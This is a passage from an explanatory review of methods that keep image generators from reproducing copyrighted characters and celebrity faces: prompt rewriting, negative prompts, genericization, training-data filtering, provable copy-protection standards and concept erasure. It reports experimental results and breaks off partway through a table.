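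A general negative prompt about copyrighted characters didn't help, presumably because those words aren't tied to a particular face or costume. The character's name worked better, but not well while the same name was also in the request. The formula suggests why. If both texts are just "Mario", the two estimates are identical and the sum reduces to $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, \text{Mario})$, the network's ordinary estimate for a picture of Mario. The negative prompt then cancels the extra push towards him but doesn't push the picture away from him. Once rewriting has removed the name from the request, the two texts differ, so the negative prompt can push the picture away from Mario.

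Together, the two measures reduced the count from 30 to about 4 with no loss in CONS. The other open image models ended with 2 to 5 characters. The combination did much less for video, at least on VideoFusion, an early model, where the count fell only from 28 to 11.

The combination works only if the system knows which character to put in the negative prompt. The main experiments supplied the right name. In a separate test on 200 descriptions of characters and 200 ordinary prompts, a language model asked whether each text resembled a copyrighted character missed 6.3% of the descriptions and flagged 3.3% of the ordinary prompts. These false alarms matter less than refusals would, because the user still gets a picture, steered away from a character they never asked for. But the ordinary prompts were unlikely to raise copyright issues, and requests for an original caped superhero would probably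 trigger more false alarms.

### Choosing the most generic picture

A different approach is to generate several pictures and show the user only the most ordinary one. Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, take the idea from copyright law, which gives broad protection to highly original works and little to expressions common in a genre. Mickey Mouse stands out from most drawings of mice, so a picture close to the average mouse should be less likely to infringe copyright.

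Their program computes an embedding for each of $n$ pictures, much as a face matcher does for faces. The distance $d$ between two pictures is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, so it is close to 0 for pictures that look alike. The estimated originality of picture $y_i$ is its average distance from the others:

$$\hat{O}(y_i) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} d(y_i, y_j)$$

The program returns the picture with the lowest value, a step the paper calls genericization. Suppose someone asks for a man with a moustache and one of 20 pictures looks like Mario. That picture will probably be far from the other 19, and the program will discard it. This fails if the prompt is so closely tied to Mario that most of the pictures show him, because choosing the most generic picture then makes the program more likely to return Mario. Chiba-Okabe and Su found a short phrase that had this effect.

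They therefore built a longer procedure, PREGen, which starts by rewriting the prompt. It then produces 20 variations of the rewritten prompt, makes a picture from each with a negative prompt, and picks the most generic. They compared it with rewriting and a negative prompt alone, using CopyCat's 50 names:

| Model | No protection | Rewriting and negative prompt | PREGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground v2.5 | 39.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
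| PixArt-α | 28.0 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 41.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

With descriptions in place of names, PREGen reduced the number of characters reproduced from 13 or 14 to zero on two of the models and to 1 on PixArt-α. The simpler method had already removed most of the characters. PREGen did better in nearly every setting, by one to three characters out of 50, but with only three runs per setting, the smaller differences could be chance. PREGen also requires a service to make 20 pictures for each one it shows. Ten worked about as well, but that is still a lot of extra computation for a company that makes millions of pictures.

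The PREGen results also show a weakness in CONS. PREGen's CONS scores were usually at least as good as those of the simpler method, but CONS measures only whether a request for Mickey Mouse produced some cartoon mouse. Chiba-Okabe and Su added a stricter score that compares the picture with everything in the user's prompt. For descriptions on Playground, this score was 0.82 without protection, 0.73 with rewriting and a negative prompt, and 0.69 with PREGen. It fell similarly on PixArt-α and changed little on Stable Diffusion XL. An illustrator who describes her own mouse in detail may therefore get a mouse that doesn't match her description. Chiba-Okabe and Su also warn that the most typical picture of a group of people may be a stereotype.

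### Asking the model to be original

Rewriting and negative prompts need extra components, so adding an instruction to avoid infringement would be easier for a company if it worked. In *Safer Prompts*, Reißinger, Li and colleagues (2025) found that two kinds of added instruction made pictures less similar to a model's training images. Sarna, Li and von Gablenz, of the reinsurer Munich Re, tested both kinds on CopyCat's characters in *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (December 2025) and had people judge the pictures.

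The chain-of-thought version lists steps: imagine a new interpretation, add a creative twist, then check that the result is legally distinct. The task-instruction version specifies an original creation with different shapes, colours and clothes. Both techniques come from language models, which can write out intermediate steps before they answer. The diffusion models in this study cannot do that, so the steps can only influence the picture as extra words in the prompt.

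The table shows the share of the 50 pictures that people judged to be infringing.

| Model | Name only | With chain of thought | With task instruction | Rewriting and negative prompt | With chain of thought too | With task instruction too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 68% | 38% | 6% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 78% | 80% | 72% | 10% | 2% | 4% |
| PixArt | 66% | 62% | 60% | 10% | 6% | 4% |

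The task instruction removed nearly all the characters on Stable Diffusion 2, even though their names were still in the prompt, but only three on each of the two other models. Sarna and colleagues suggest this is because larger models memorise characters more thoroughly. Another reason may be that they tried five wordings on Stable Diffusion 2 and kept the one that did best there. The extra instructions helped once the company was already rewriting prompts and using a negative prompt, but a difference of 2 percentage points is a single picture.

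Reducing the number of characters again made the pictures less faithful to the user's request. On Stable Diffusion 2, adding the character's name as a negative prompt reduced the relevance score by about 15%. On Stable Diffusion 3, some negative prompts produced only an empty background. Such a picture infringes nothing and counts as a success in the table, though it is probably not what the user wanted. The instructions alone usually reduced relevance by 5% or less.

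### Commercial models in March 2026

None of these later experiments covered the services most people use. Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, tested 11 commercial models and three open ones in March 2026. Most of the researchers work at Sony AI, part of a group that owns many characters. They sent each model 1,809 prompts about 201 characters, celebrities and company logos. Some prompts named the subject and others only described it. The researchers recorded how often each model refused and how often a detector recognised any character, celebrity or logo in the result.

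| Commercial model | Prompts refused | Prompts that produced something recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Image Ultra (Stability AI) | 1% | 38% |
| Imagen 4 (Google) | 5% | 49% |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 11% | 45% |
| DALL·E 3 (OpenAI) | 11% | 18% |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 16% | 40% |
| Gen-4 Image (Runway) | 31% | 19% |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 37% | 14% |
| Titan Image G2 (Amazon) | 50% | 17% |

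The three open models, which have no filter, refused nothing and produced something recognisable for 34% to 44% of the prompts. Google's models and GPT Image 1 were in that range or above it. Their filters may still have blocked some characters, because a better image model also draws characters better, and nobody outside the companies can switch the filters off to compare.

DALL·E 3 and Nano Banana refused equally often, but DALL·E 3 produced far fewer recognisable characters. The most likely explanation is that DALL·E 3 rewrites prompts, which can remove a character without a refusal. It is also older and may draw some characters less well.

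The Amazon and Runway models refused about 80% of the prompts that contained a name. Most of the named prompts they accepted were for logos, so they blocked named characters and celebrities almost every time. They refused descriptions much less often. Averaged over all 14 models, named prompts produced something recognisable about half the time and descriptions a little over a quarter of the time. Models were still vulnerable to descriptions two years after He and colleagues found this weakness in 2024.

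Sixty-word descriptions produced a recognisable superhero 48% of the time but a recognisable celebrity only 8% of the time. A few words can capture a costume, but a description of Daniel Craig as having "short dark hair and blue eyes" also fits many other men. Hoag and colleagues acknowledge that some of their celebrity descriptions were generic, and they note that developers may also have removed faces from the training data or altered them in the output. Indirect text prompts nevertheless seem to be a smaller problem for likenesses than for characters.

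The study did not measure wrongful blocks, because all its prompts were about protected material. A model that refused half of all requests for cartoon animals would still score very well. The companies' error codes did not show whether a prompt filter or an output classifier had blocked a request. The study does not cover the image models OpenAI has released since, including ChatGPT Images 2.5.

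### What a detector's score means for infringement

The number of characters counted depends partly on the detector. For PixArt-α and the same 50 names, He and colleagues counted about 25 characters with GPT-4V, Chiba-Okabe and Su counted 28 with the newer GPT-4o, and Sarna and colleagues counted 33 with human judges. Their prompts and settings also differed a little, so the detectors may not explain the whole gap. Comparisons within one study are therefore much safer than comparisons between studies. Even within CopyCat, a detector with a 17.5% error rate would mislabel roughly nine of 50 pictures. Such errors can't explain the fall from 30 characters to 4, but the difference between 4 and 5 is too small to be meaningful.

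Detectors are especially poor at near misses, pictures that resemble a protected character but don't show one. *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025) tested seven models on 1,000 pictures that either showed one of five famous characters or merely resembled one. Claude 3.5 flagged every picture that showed a character, but only 42% to 64% of the pictures it flagged actually did. Pictures showing a character made up 41% to 64% of the total, so flagging everything would have worked about as well. Giving labelled examples raised the share of correct flags to between 44% and 75%. When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini to justify its false alarms, it cited single features, such as a pose like Spider-Man's. The researchers had asked for a plausible reason why the picture infringed, so the answers may not reflect how the model reached its original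 verdict.

This problem persists in newer models. Hoag and colleagues tried 14 detectors and chose the best, which correctly classified 68% of nearly 15,000 hand-labelled pictures. It tended to flag protected material where there was none, so the rates for commercial models may be somewhat too high.

GPT-4V's accuracy in CopyCat also depended on the wording of the question, dropping from 82.5% to 69% when the question named the character to look for. *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026) scores its attempts to suppress ten characters by asking GPT-4o mini whether a picture shows the named character. GPT-4o mini is newer and may handle that wording better, but the wording is still a reason for caution about the scores.

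Even a perfect detector would not settle whether a picture infringes copyright. *AMCR* (2025) proposes a system that finds infringement whenever a similarity score passes a set threshold. With DETECT, by contrast, He and colleagues treat a recognisable character only as a sign that a court is more likely to find infringement. A court may also have to consider fair use, and a studio may have licensed the picture. CopyCat's list also includes characters with public-domain versions, such as Winnie-the-Pooh and Cinderella, so a detector could count a lawful drawing of one of them as a failure.

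The opposite error is likely with obscure characters. A detector can only recognise characters it has learned, and Hoag and colleagues warn that theirs probably recognises mainstream ones better. If a model reproduced a self-published cartoonist's character, the detector could miss it every time, and the score would not rise.

A company can avoid some of these problems by testing whether a filter follows the company's own list of characters to block. *InGuard* (2026) uses test prompts that name five characters the filter must block, including Elsa and SpongeBob. Other prompts ask for lookalikes or for copyrighted characters that are not on the list, and the filter should allow these. The test measures wrongful blocks, which CopyCat's two scores do not, but a filter can pass it while allowing every copyrighted character the company left off its list.

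## What happens when people and characters are left out of the training data

Prompt and output filters have to stop a model from showing a face or costume that it can already draw. A developer could instead remove pictures of the person or character before training, so that the model never learns to draw them. A search for these pictures will always miss some, so this works only if the model needs more pictures than the search missed to learn the face or costume.

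### How many pictures it takes to learn a face

In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (2024), Verma, Rassin and colleagues estimated the smallest number of training pictures of a person, or of an artist's work, from which a model produces a recognisable imitation. They call this number the imitation threshold, and they revised their estimates in *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2025).

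The most direct experiment would train the same model many times, each time with a different number $k$ of pictures of one person:

$$\text{threshold} = \min\{k : \text{the model trained on } k \text{ pictures draws the person recognisably}\}$$

Verma and colleagues estimate that training models on different numbers of one person's pictures would cost about $10 million for someone with 100,000 pictures. They therefore compared different people within existing models. A person with 300 pictures in the training set stands in for a film star whose pictures have been filtered down to 300.

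They used three versions of Stable Diffusion and an earlier latent diffusion model because all four were trained on public LAION picture collections. They listed 400 celebrities, 400 politicians, 400 classical artists and 400 modern artists. The number of pictures per person ranged from zero to about 362,000, for Donald Trump.

To count a person's pictures, they first searched the captions for the name. Only about 60% of the pictures found this way showed the person. For example, some captions mention Mary Lee Pfeiffer, Tom Cruise's mother, when she isn't in the picture. So they compared the face embeddings in each picture with those of up to ten reference photographs they had checked by hand, and counted only close matches. For names with more than 100,000 captions, they checked a sample and scaled up the result.

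To score imitation, they had the model make 1,000 pictures of each person from prompts such as "close-up headshot of" followed by the name. The score is the average similarity between the embeddings of these pictures and those of the most similar training photographs. They then sorted the 400 people by number of training pictures and ran a standard algorithm that finds where the average of a series changes sharply. Scores stay close to 0 for people with few training pictures, and the first sharp rise is taken as the threshold.

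| Training set | Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | Latent diffusion model | 626 | 449 | 416 | 412 |
| LAION-2B-en | Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 399 | 284 | 304 | 208 |
| LAION-2B-en | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 371 | 302 | 302 | 212 |
| LAION-5B | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 617 | 385 | 330 | 292 |

These numbers are approximate and depend on the method. When Verma and colleagues repeated the calculation on random subsets of the celebrities, the threshold of 399 typically moved by about 85 in either direction. The 2024 version compared each generated picture with all the training pictures rather than the ten most similar, and put the threshold for classical artists on Stable Diffusion 1.1 at 112 instead of 304.

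People's judgements roughly agree with the threshold for faces. Fifteen participants rated how closely generated pictures resembled 40 celebrities, half above the threshold and half below. The threshold correctly predicted whether people would see a resemblance for 82.5% of the celebrities, compared with about 50% for guessing.

### Whether the count is the cause

Famous and obscure people differ in more than the number of pictures, so comparing them shows how that number affects imitation only under three assumptions. People on the same list must be interchangeable, so that any two with 300 pictures would be imitated equally well. Any other factor that affects imitation must not vary with the number of pictures. Each picture of a person must contribute equally to what the model learns.

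Verma and colleagues tested all three assumptions and concluded that they hold, but some of the tests are weak. For the first, they took pairs of people whose counts differed by fewer than ten pictures and found that the average difference in score was close to zero. Positive and negative differences cancel out in an average, so it could be near zero even if the scores within each pair were far apart. They also plotted the individual differences and described them as very small, which is better evidence.

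For the second test, they further trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on between 50 and 800 pictures of ten politicians who became well known only after its release, mixed with 10,000 ordinary pictures. Because they chose the number of pictures themselves, fame cannot explain the result. At 250 pictures, the politicians' average imitation score reached 0.26, the usual level for politicians above the threshold. The original estimate of the threshold for that model was 234 pictures.

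The agreement is encouraging, but the scores in this experiment rose gradually:

| Pictures of each politician | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation score | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

The score with 100 pictures was already more than half the score with 250. A developer who leaves 200 pictures in the training set therefore can't count on the model having learned nothing about the face. The extra training may also exaggerate the effect of small counts, because a few hundred pictures are a far larger share of 10,000 than of 2.3 billion.

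The third assumption is the least convincing. Verma and colleagues drew 20 random samples of 400 pictures of the same politician and found that the model learned about equally well from each. That shows that random mixtures are about equally useful, but the model could still learn more from a close-up than from a crowd scene, and their own results suggest that it does. Cacee Cobb, an American television personality, had 706 pictures, well above the threshold, but she was alone in only six of them, and the model imitated her poorly. Politicians in the study had about twice as many solo pictures as celebrities, which probably explains why the threshold for politicians is lower.

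A few hundred pictures is therefore a reasonable estimate for these models, though not a safe limit for every face. Verma and colleagues do not claim that the estimate applies to other models. Newer developers often rewrite captions to name the people shown, as Tencent does, which could lower the number of pictures needed.

### How many pictures a filter may miss

An obscure person with 50 pictures on the web is already well below the threshold, so a filter would add little protection. For a celebrity, the filter has to catch almost every picture. To leave fewer than 399 pictures in the training set of Stable Diffusion 1.1, it could miss only about one in 26 pictures of the novelist Stephen King, one in 225 of Johnny Depp and one in 900 of Trump.

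Searching captions for names cannot reach that standard. The actor Thandiwe Newton had only 172 pictures under that spelling, yet the model imitated her well. Verma and colleagues found another 12,177 under "Thandie Newton", the name she had used for most of her career. A filter with only the current spelling would have removed just 1.4% of her pictures. Other people whom the model imitated well despite low counts also turned out to have aliases.

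Captions often omit the person's name. Verma and colleagues ran a face matcher on 100,000 random pictures from the collection, looking for ten of the most famous people on their list. It returned 120 matches, only six of which had the person's name in the caption, so a caption search would have missed 95% of them. They consider the problem negligible because the unnamed pictures of any one person made up at most 0.05% of the sample, but a filter's effectiveness depends on the share of that person's pictures it misses.

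The true share is probably lower, since some matches must be lookalikes. The sample is also odd. By the paper's own count, about 16 of 100,000 random pictures should show Trump and name him in the caption, but the sample contained none. Pictures that don't name him do little to teach the model to link his name to his face. The model can still learn to link his face to other words in the caption, such as "president", so an indirect prompt could still produce his likeness.

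A developer who wants to remove faces thoroughly therefore has to run a face matcher over the pictures themselves. This takes a lot of computation for billions of pictures and will also remove some lookalikes. The filter can still err on the side of removing too much, because wrongly removing a training picture does much less harm than wrongly refusing a request. The model has many other pictures to learn from, and no user is turned away.

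### The Snoopy problem

The threshold study covered faces and artists' styles but not characters, which are probably harder to remove. In a 2023 article, *Copyright Safety for Generative AI*, the law professor Matthew Sag named this problem after Snoopy, the beagle in *Peanuts*. It is hard to get Midjourney to reproduce a particular painting by Salvador Dalí but easy to get a picture of Snoopy or Mickey Mouse that would, on its face, infringe copyright.

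This is because Snoopy has the same white body, black ears and round nose in thousands of different drawings, whether he is asleep on his kennel, dancing or typing a novel. The captions also keep using his name. Training rewards the model for learning whatever reliably goes with a word, so it learns exactly the features that make Snoopy distinctive enough for copyright to protect him. A Dalí painting is one complicated arrangement, and training does little to make the model store its details unless the training set contains many copies of it.

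Copyright law makes this worse because a recognisable sketch can infringe the copyright in a character, while infringing a literary work requires much closer copying, as Sag points out in a later article. Even a model that has learned only roughly what Snoopy looks like may therefore produce infringing images.

Deduplication, one of the ten practices that Sag recommends to developers, removes repeated copies and near-copies of a picture, which makes a model less likely to reproduce that picture. But pictures of Snoopy dancing and Snoopy typing are not duplicates by any ordinary measure, so both stay in the training data and the model can still learn the character. Removing individual works at their owners' request has the same weakness. If a developer deleted 1,000 strips listed by the owner of *Peanuts*, fan drawings, photographs of toys and pictures of tattoos would remain.

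Sag's other example is Banksy's stencil of a girl with a balloon, a simple image that appears repeatedly under the same label. Deduplication should help more there, since many of the pictures are close copies of one work, but it would still miss some photographs taken from different angles or on different walls.

### A guarantee for each picture but not for the character

Some researchers have tried to prove that a model will not copy its training data, instead of searching the data for everything that might cause trouble. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) proposed a standard called near access-freeness, which compares a model with a "safe" model that never had access to the copyrighted work. The standard draws on US copyright law, which requires a plaintiff to show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially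 similar.

Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model produces picture $y$ from prompt $x$, and let $\text{safe}_C$ be a model trained without the protected work $C$. The model is $k$-near access-free if, for every protected work, prompt and picture,

$$p(y \mid x) \le 2^{k} \cdot \text{safe}_C(y \mid x)$$

If $k$ is 1, the model can be at most twice as likely as the safe model to produce any given picture. The safe model has almost no chance of producing a detailed painting that wasn't in its training data, so the model has almost no chance either.

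Training a separate safe model for every protected work would be impossibly expensive, but Vyas and colleagues found a way to manage with two. They divide the training data into halves and train one model on each. If a work appears in only one half, the model trained on the other half is safe for that work. The final model gives each picture the lower of the two models' probabilities, rescaled so that they add up to 1:

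$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\min\{q_1(y \mid x),\, q_2(y \mid x)\}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the two models, and $Z(x)$ is the sum, over all outputs, of the lower of the two models' probabilities. The guarantee holds for prompt $x$ with $k = \log_2(1/Z(x))$.

Suppose the first half contains a drawing of Snoopy on his kennel and the second half contains a drawing of him dancing. Each half also has hundreds of other pictures of him. When asked for Snoopy, each model copies the drawing from its half 10% of the time and otherwise makes a new picture of him. For simplicity, assume both models make the same new pictures with the same probabilities.

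| | Copy of the kennel drawing | Copy of the dancing drawing | New picture of Snoopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Second model | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| Lower of the two | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| After rescaling | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The method has removed both copies. $Z$ is 0.9, so $k$ is about 0.15 and the final model is at most 1.11 times as likely as the safe model to produce any picture. This is a strong guarantee for each drawing, but every picture the model makes still shows Snoopy. The safe model for the kennel drawing learned Snoopy from the other half of the data, so staying close to it doesn't prevent the final model from drawing him.

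Vyas and colleagues acknowledge the general issue. They state that a work must not share protected content with many other items in the data, and they suggest grouping related works and removing them together. They also define the protected item as a single artwork rather than an artist's whole output, because copyright doesn't cover style. That reasoning works for Dalí's style, but a character is itself protected and appears in many artworks.

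The method could protect Snoopy if a developer put every picture of him in the same half of the training data. The model trained on the other half would then draw some other beagle, and taking the lower of the two models' probabilities would remove Snoopy from the result. But the developer would have to find all or nearly all of those pictures, and anyone who can do that could delete them instead.

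### Cohen's objection and the clean room

Cohen (2025) showed in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that near access-freeness can fail even for single works. In one of his proofs, $k$ is small for every prompt, but each answer reveals a little about the training data. A user who sends enough prompts can reconstruct all of it, because the guarantee covers only one answer at a time.

His other proof uses the rescaling step. Suppose only the first half of the data contains a certain poem, and the first model always returns it when a prompt describes the poem's ideas. The second model was not trained on the poem and spreads its probability over every possible text, including a one-in-a-trillion chance of these exact words. The lower of the two probabilities is zero for every other text and one in a trillion for the poem, so after rescaling the poem has a probability of 1. The formula for $k$ is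 still correct, but it gives about 40 for this prompt, which is high enough to allow the poem to be copied every time.

Cohen built these training methods to make the definition fail, so his proofs don't show that a normal image generator would behave this way. He accepts that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in many ordinary settings. He also reviews experiments by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi that are closer to practice. They fine-tuned an image model repeatedly on a target picture and protected it with a version of the method. Prompting the protected model with the picture's original caption still produced an infringing image 0.4% of the time, and generating many pictures and keeping the closest raised this to 13.6%. Cohen notes that their version differed from the original method in an important way, which leaves some doubt about what the results show.

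Vyas and colleagues argue that if a user pastes a protected text into the prompt and asks for it back, the model is no more to blame than a word processor. This argument does not cover Cohen's poem, where the user supplied only ideas that anyone is free to use.

Cohen also raises a legal objection, taken from Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, that someone who copied a work cannot defend themselves by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. In the Snoopy example, the guarantee amounts to that defense, since the model would have learned him from the other half anyway.

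Cohen proposes a different standard, modelled on the "clean rooms" in which engineers rebuild a product from its specifications without seeing the original. If a user would be very unlikely to copy a work using a model trained without it or anything derived from it, the user should also be unlikely to copy it using the real model. He proves that a developer can meet this standard by training with differential privacy, which limits how much any single item can change the model, on what he calls a golden dataset. In such a dataset, at most one item derives from any copyrighted work. It could include the cover of the Beatles' *Abbey Road* or one parody of it, but not both.

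Applied to characters, this rule would allow only one picture of Snoopy, which directly addresses the Snoopy problem. Models seem to need a few hundred pictures to reproduce a character, so the rule is far stricter than that threshold. Cohen thinks a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and calls one large enough to train a general model from scratch "hopeless". The proven limit on copying also weakens as the number of copyrighted works grows, so he regards the result as mostly theoretical.

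### Models trained on licensed data

A more practical option for companies is to train only on material they have permission to use. Adobe markets its Firefly image generator as trained this way, and the start-up Moonvalley does the same with its video model Marey. Vyas and colleagues suggested that a small, carefully checked and licensed dataset would produce a safe model. Cohen disagrees, because a licensed work that derives from someone else's work can still lead the model to copy the original.

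Suppose a photographer licenses pictures of a comic convention to a stock library. The photographer owns the rights to the photographs but not to the Spider-Man costumes in them. A model trained only on licensed images like these may still learn to generate Spider-Man. Licensed film footage raises the same problem with the actors' faces.

Protected characters can also enter the training data through images made by other generators. Bloomberg reported in April 2024 that about 5% of the pictures used to train Firefly came from other AI tools, including Midjourney, because Adobe's stock library accepted AI-generated submissions. These pictures did not necessarily show protected characters, and Adobe had moderators checking submissions. But a picture from a model that can draw Mario may show a figure very like him with a caption such as "cheerful plumber", and a search for his name would not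 find it.

A large licensed library could easily contain hundreds of pictures of one actor without anyone noticing. In a library of 300 million pictures, for example, 400 pictures of an actor would be one in 750,000. However, stock libraries generally require a signed release from recognisable people before they sell a photograph for commercial use, which should keep out most film stars. A model trained on such a library can therefore probably reproduce far fewer famous faces than one trained on the open web.

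### Whether a description can bring back what a filter removed

Even if a filter removes every picture of a person or character, a user can still describe them in a prompt. This probably matters little for faces. In the threshold study, models prompted with the names of people who appeared in few or no training pictures produced faces unlike theirs. A description is usually too generic to help much, so a user who wants a particular face would have to supply a photograph or teach the model that face after its initial training.

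Characters are easier to describe in words than real people are. A model trained without images of Mario would still learn red caps, blue overalls and thick moustaches from ordinary photographs, and it could combine them on request. The result might differ from Nintendo's drawings in its proportions and face but still be recognisable, which can be enough to infringe.

In tests by Hoag and colleagues in March 2026, descriptions produced superheroes far more often than celebrities, which fits this difference. But the tests could not separate the effect of the training data from that of other safeguards, and most of the models had probably been trained on many pictures of superheroes. A cleaner experiment would train the same model with and without one character and give both versions the same descriptions. If the version trained without the character still produced recognisable pictures of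 it, those pictures would show how much of the problem data filtering cannot remove.

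## Erasing celebrities and characters from a trained model

Once a model has been trained, filtering its training data helps only if the developer trains it again. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on data filtered to remove explicit pictures, took about 150,000 hours of processor time to train. In the paper's tests, it still produced about half as many pictures with exposed body parts as the earlier version 1.4. Concept erasure instead changes the weights of the finished model, which usually takes between a few seconds and a few hours.

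Three erasure methods from 2023 and 2024, all built for early versions of Stable Diffusion, became the usual points of comparison for later work.

### Training a model to steer away from a name

The first, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the name of what it should erase. The developer makes two copies of the model, freezes one and trains the other. At each of 1,000 training steps, the copy in training makes a partly finished picture from a prompt such as "Tom Cruise". The frozen copy then estimates the noise in that picture twice, once with the name and once with an empty prompt. The difference between the two estimates is the name's contribution, which points towards Cruise's face. ESD trains the other copy to go the opposite way:

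$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t, t)\big]$$

Here $x_t$ is the partly finished picture at step $t$, and $c$ is the name to erase. The frozen copy's noise estimate is $\epsilon_{\theta^*}$, which uses the name as its prompt if $c$ appears in the brackets and an empty prompt otherwise. $\epsilon_\theta$ is the noise estimate from the copy being trained, and $\eta$ sets how strongly the method pushes away from the name.

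The arithmetic resembles that of a negative prompt, but the result is stored in the weights, so a service doesn't have to identify which character a user is asking for before steering the model away from that character.

ESD comes in two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt affects the picture. When Gandikota and colleagues used it to erase Van Gogh, prompts naming him no longer produced his style, and other painters' styles hardly changed. ESD-u changes the other layers and removes a visual feature even if the prompt never mentions it, but it also removed aspects of Van Gogh's style from other artists' pictures. A developer erasing Mario would face the same choice. With ESD-x, a prompt for a plumber in a red cap might still produce him, while ESD-u might distort pictures of other men with moustaches.

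### Redirecting a name in one calculation

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced the training with a single calculation. Their method, UCE, edits two matrices in each cross-attention layer. One turns a word's numerical code into a "key", which determines which regions of the picture the word affects. The other turns it into a "value", which determines what the word contributes there. UCE replaces each old matrix $W^{\text{old}}$ with the matrix $W$ that minimises

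$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \lVert W c_i - W^{\text{old}} c_i^{*} \rVert_2^2 \;+\; \sum_{c_j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j \rVert_2^2$$

$E$ is the list of names to erase, and $P$ is the list of names to preserve. Each $c$ is the code of a name, and $c_i^{*}$ is the code of a replacement such as "a person". The first sum is small if "Tom Cruise" now has the effect that "a person" used to have. The second sum is small if the preserved names work as before.

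This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a straight line to points on a graph, so it has an exact solution. Let the columns of a matrix $C$ be the codes of all the names on both lists. Let the columns of $V$ be the results that $W$ should give for them, which are $W^{\text{old}} c_i^{*}$ for a name to erase and $W^{\text{old}} c_j$ for a name to preserve. Then

$$W = V C^{T}\,(C C^{T})^{-1}$$

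A computer can calculate the edit for many names at once in less than a minute. To find how many names could be erased before the model suffered, Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 artists, erased some and preserved the rest. They measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs; lower is better. The original model scored 14.5. With 100 artists erased it scored 15.1, but with 500 erased it scored 72.4, and the pictures no longer matched their prompts well.

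### One hundred celebrities at once

The third method addresses a problem that UCE leaves open. The text encoder mixes information between the words of a prompt, so the codes for the words around a name also contain some information about the name. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the code for "puppy" and found that Stable Diffusion could still draw a puppy from the other words' codes.

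The first of MACE's three steps uses a calculation much like UCE's to change the cross-attention weights, so that the words around a celebrity's name have the same effect as if the prompt had said "a person" instead.

Next, MACE trains a small adapter for each name. The model generates eight pictures of the person, a second program marks where the person appears, and training weakens the name's influence on that region. Training concentrates on the later stages of denoising. In the early stages, portraits of the actors Paul Walker and Paul Wesley are both just a vague outline of a face, so changes there could affect pictures of anyone called Paul.

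Finally, another exact calculation merges all the adapters into one set of weights while limiting how much they interfere with one another.

To test MACE, Lu and colleagues chose 200 celebrities whom Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew well. They erased 100 of them, including Bryan Cranston, and kept the other 100, including his *Breaking Bad* co-star Aaron Paul. They then generated 25 pictures of each person from prompts such as "a portrait of Bryan Cranston" and used the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, an open-source face classifier, to identify the person in each picture. They also tested the method with parts left out.

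| Model | Erased people recognised | Retained people recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| First step of MACE only | 67.8% | 85.1% |
| All three steps, without the focus on later stages | 18.7% | 61.8% |
| Full MACE | 4.3% | 84.6% |

Asking for an erased person 25 times would still produce about one recognisable picture on average. The model also produced about a tenth fewer recognisable pictures of the 100 retained people, even though MACE received their names as a list to protect. This loss is larger than the headline result suggests. The experiment did not cover celebrities outside both lists, who may fare worse. It also did not cover indirect prompts, as every prompt contained a name.

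Lu and colleagues give exact figures for general image quality in a parallel test with 100 artists. The FID improved slightly, from 14.0 to 12.7, while the score for how well pictures matched their prompts fell from 31.3 to 29.5. They found no consistent trend in either measure across their tests, including those on celebrities, and considered the changes acceptable.

ESD also suppressed the 100 celebrities, but fewer of its pictures contained a face, which is a poor result for someone who asked for a portrait. This happens because ESD's formula specifies what the model should move away from but not what it should draw instead. UCE's image quality broke down once Lu and colleagues erased more than ten celebrities. It held up better when UCE's developers erased 100 artists, probably in large part because they preserved 900 others, compared with only 100 in the celebrity test.

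### Damage to Bill Murray, Mickey Mouse and bananas

Shared names cause some of the unintended damage to other people's likenesses. Other methods struggled to erase Bill Clinton while preserving the actor Bill Murray, who was not on MACE's erasure list. MACE did better in the examples Lu and colleagues show. Shared facial features could cause similar trouble, since the method has to separate one face from others that use many of the same weights, but this experiment did not measure lookalikes separately.

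Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, looked for side effects more systematically. They erased ten celebrities and ten characters, one at a time, from Stable Diffusion 1.5. They tested each erasure with 10,000 varied prompts to see whether the person or character still appeared. They then took the 100 dictionary entries that an image-and-text model rated closest to the erased name, generated ten pictures for each, and counted how many showed what the entry named.

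| Method | Celebrity still appears | Related words drawn correctly | Character still appears | Related words drawn correctly |
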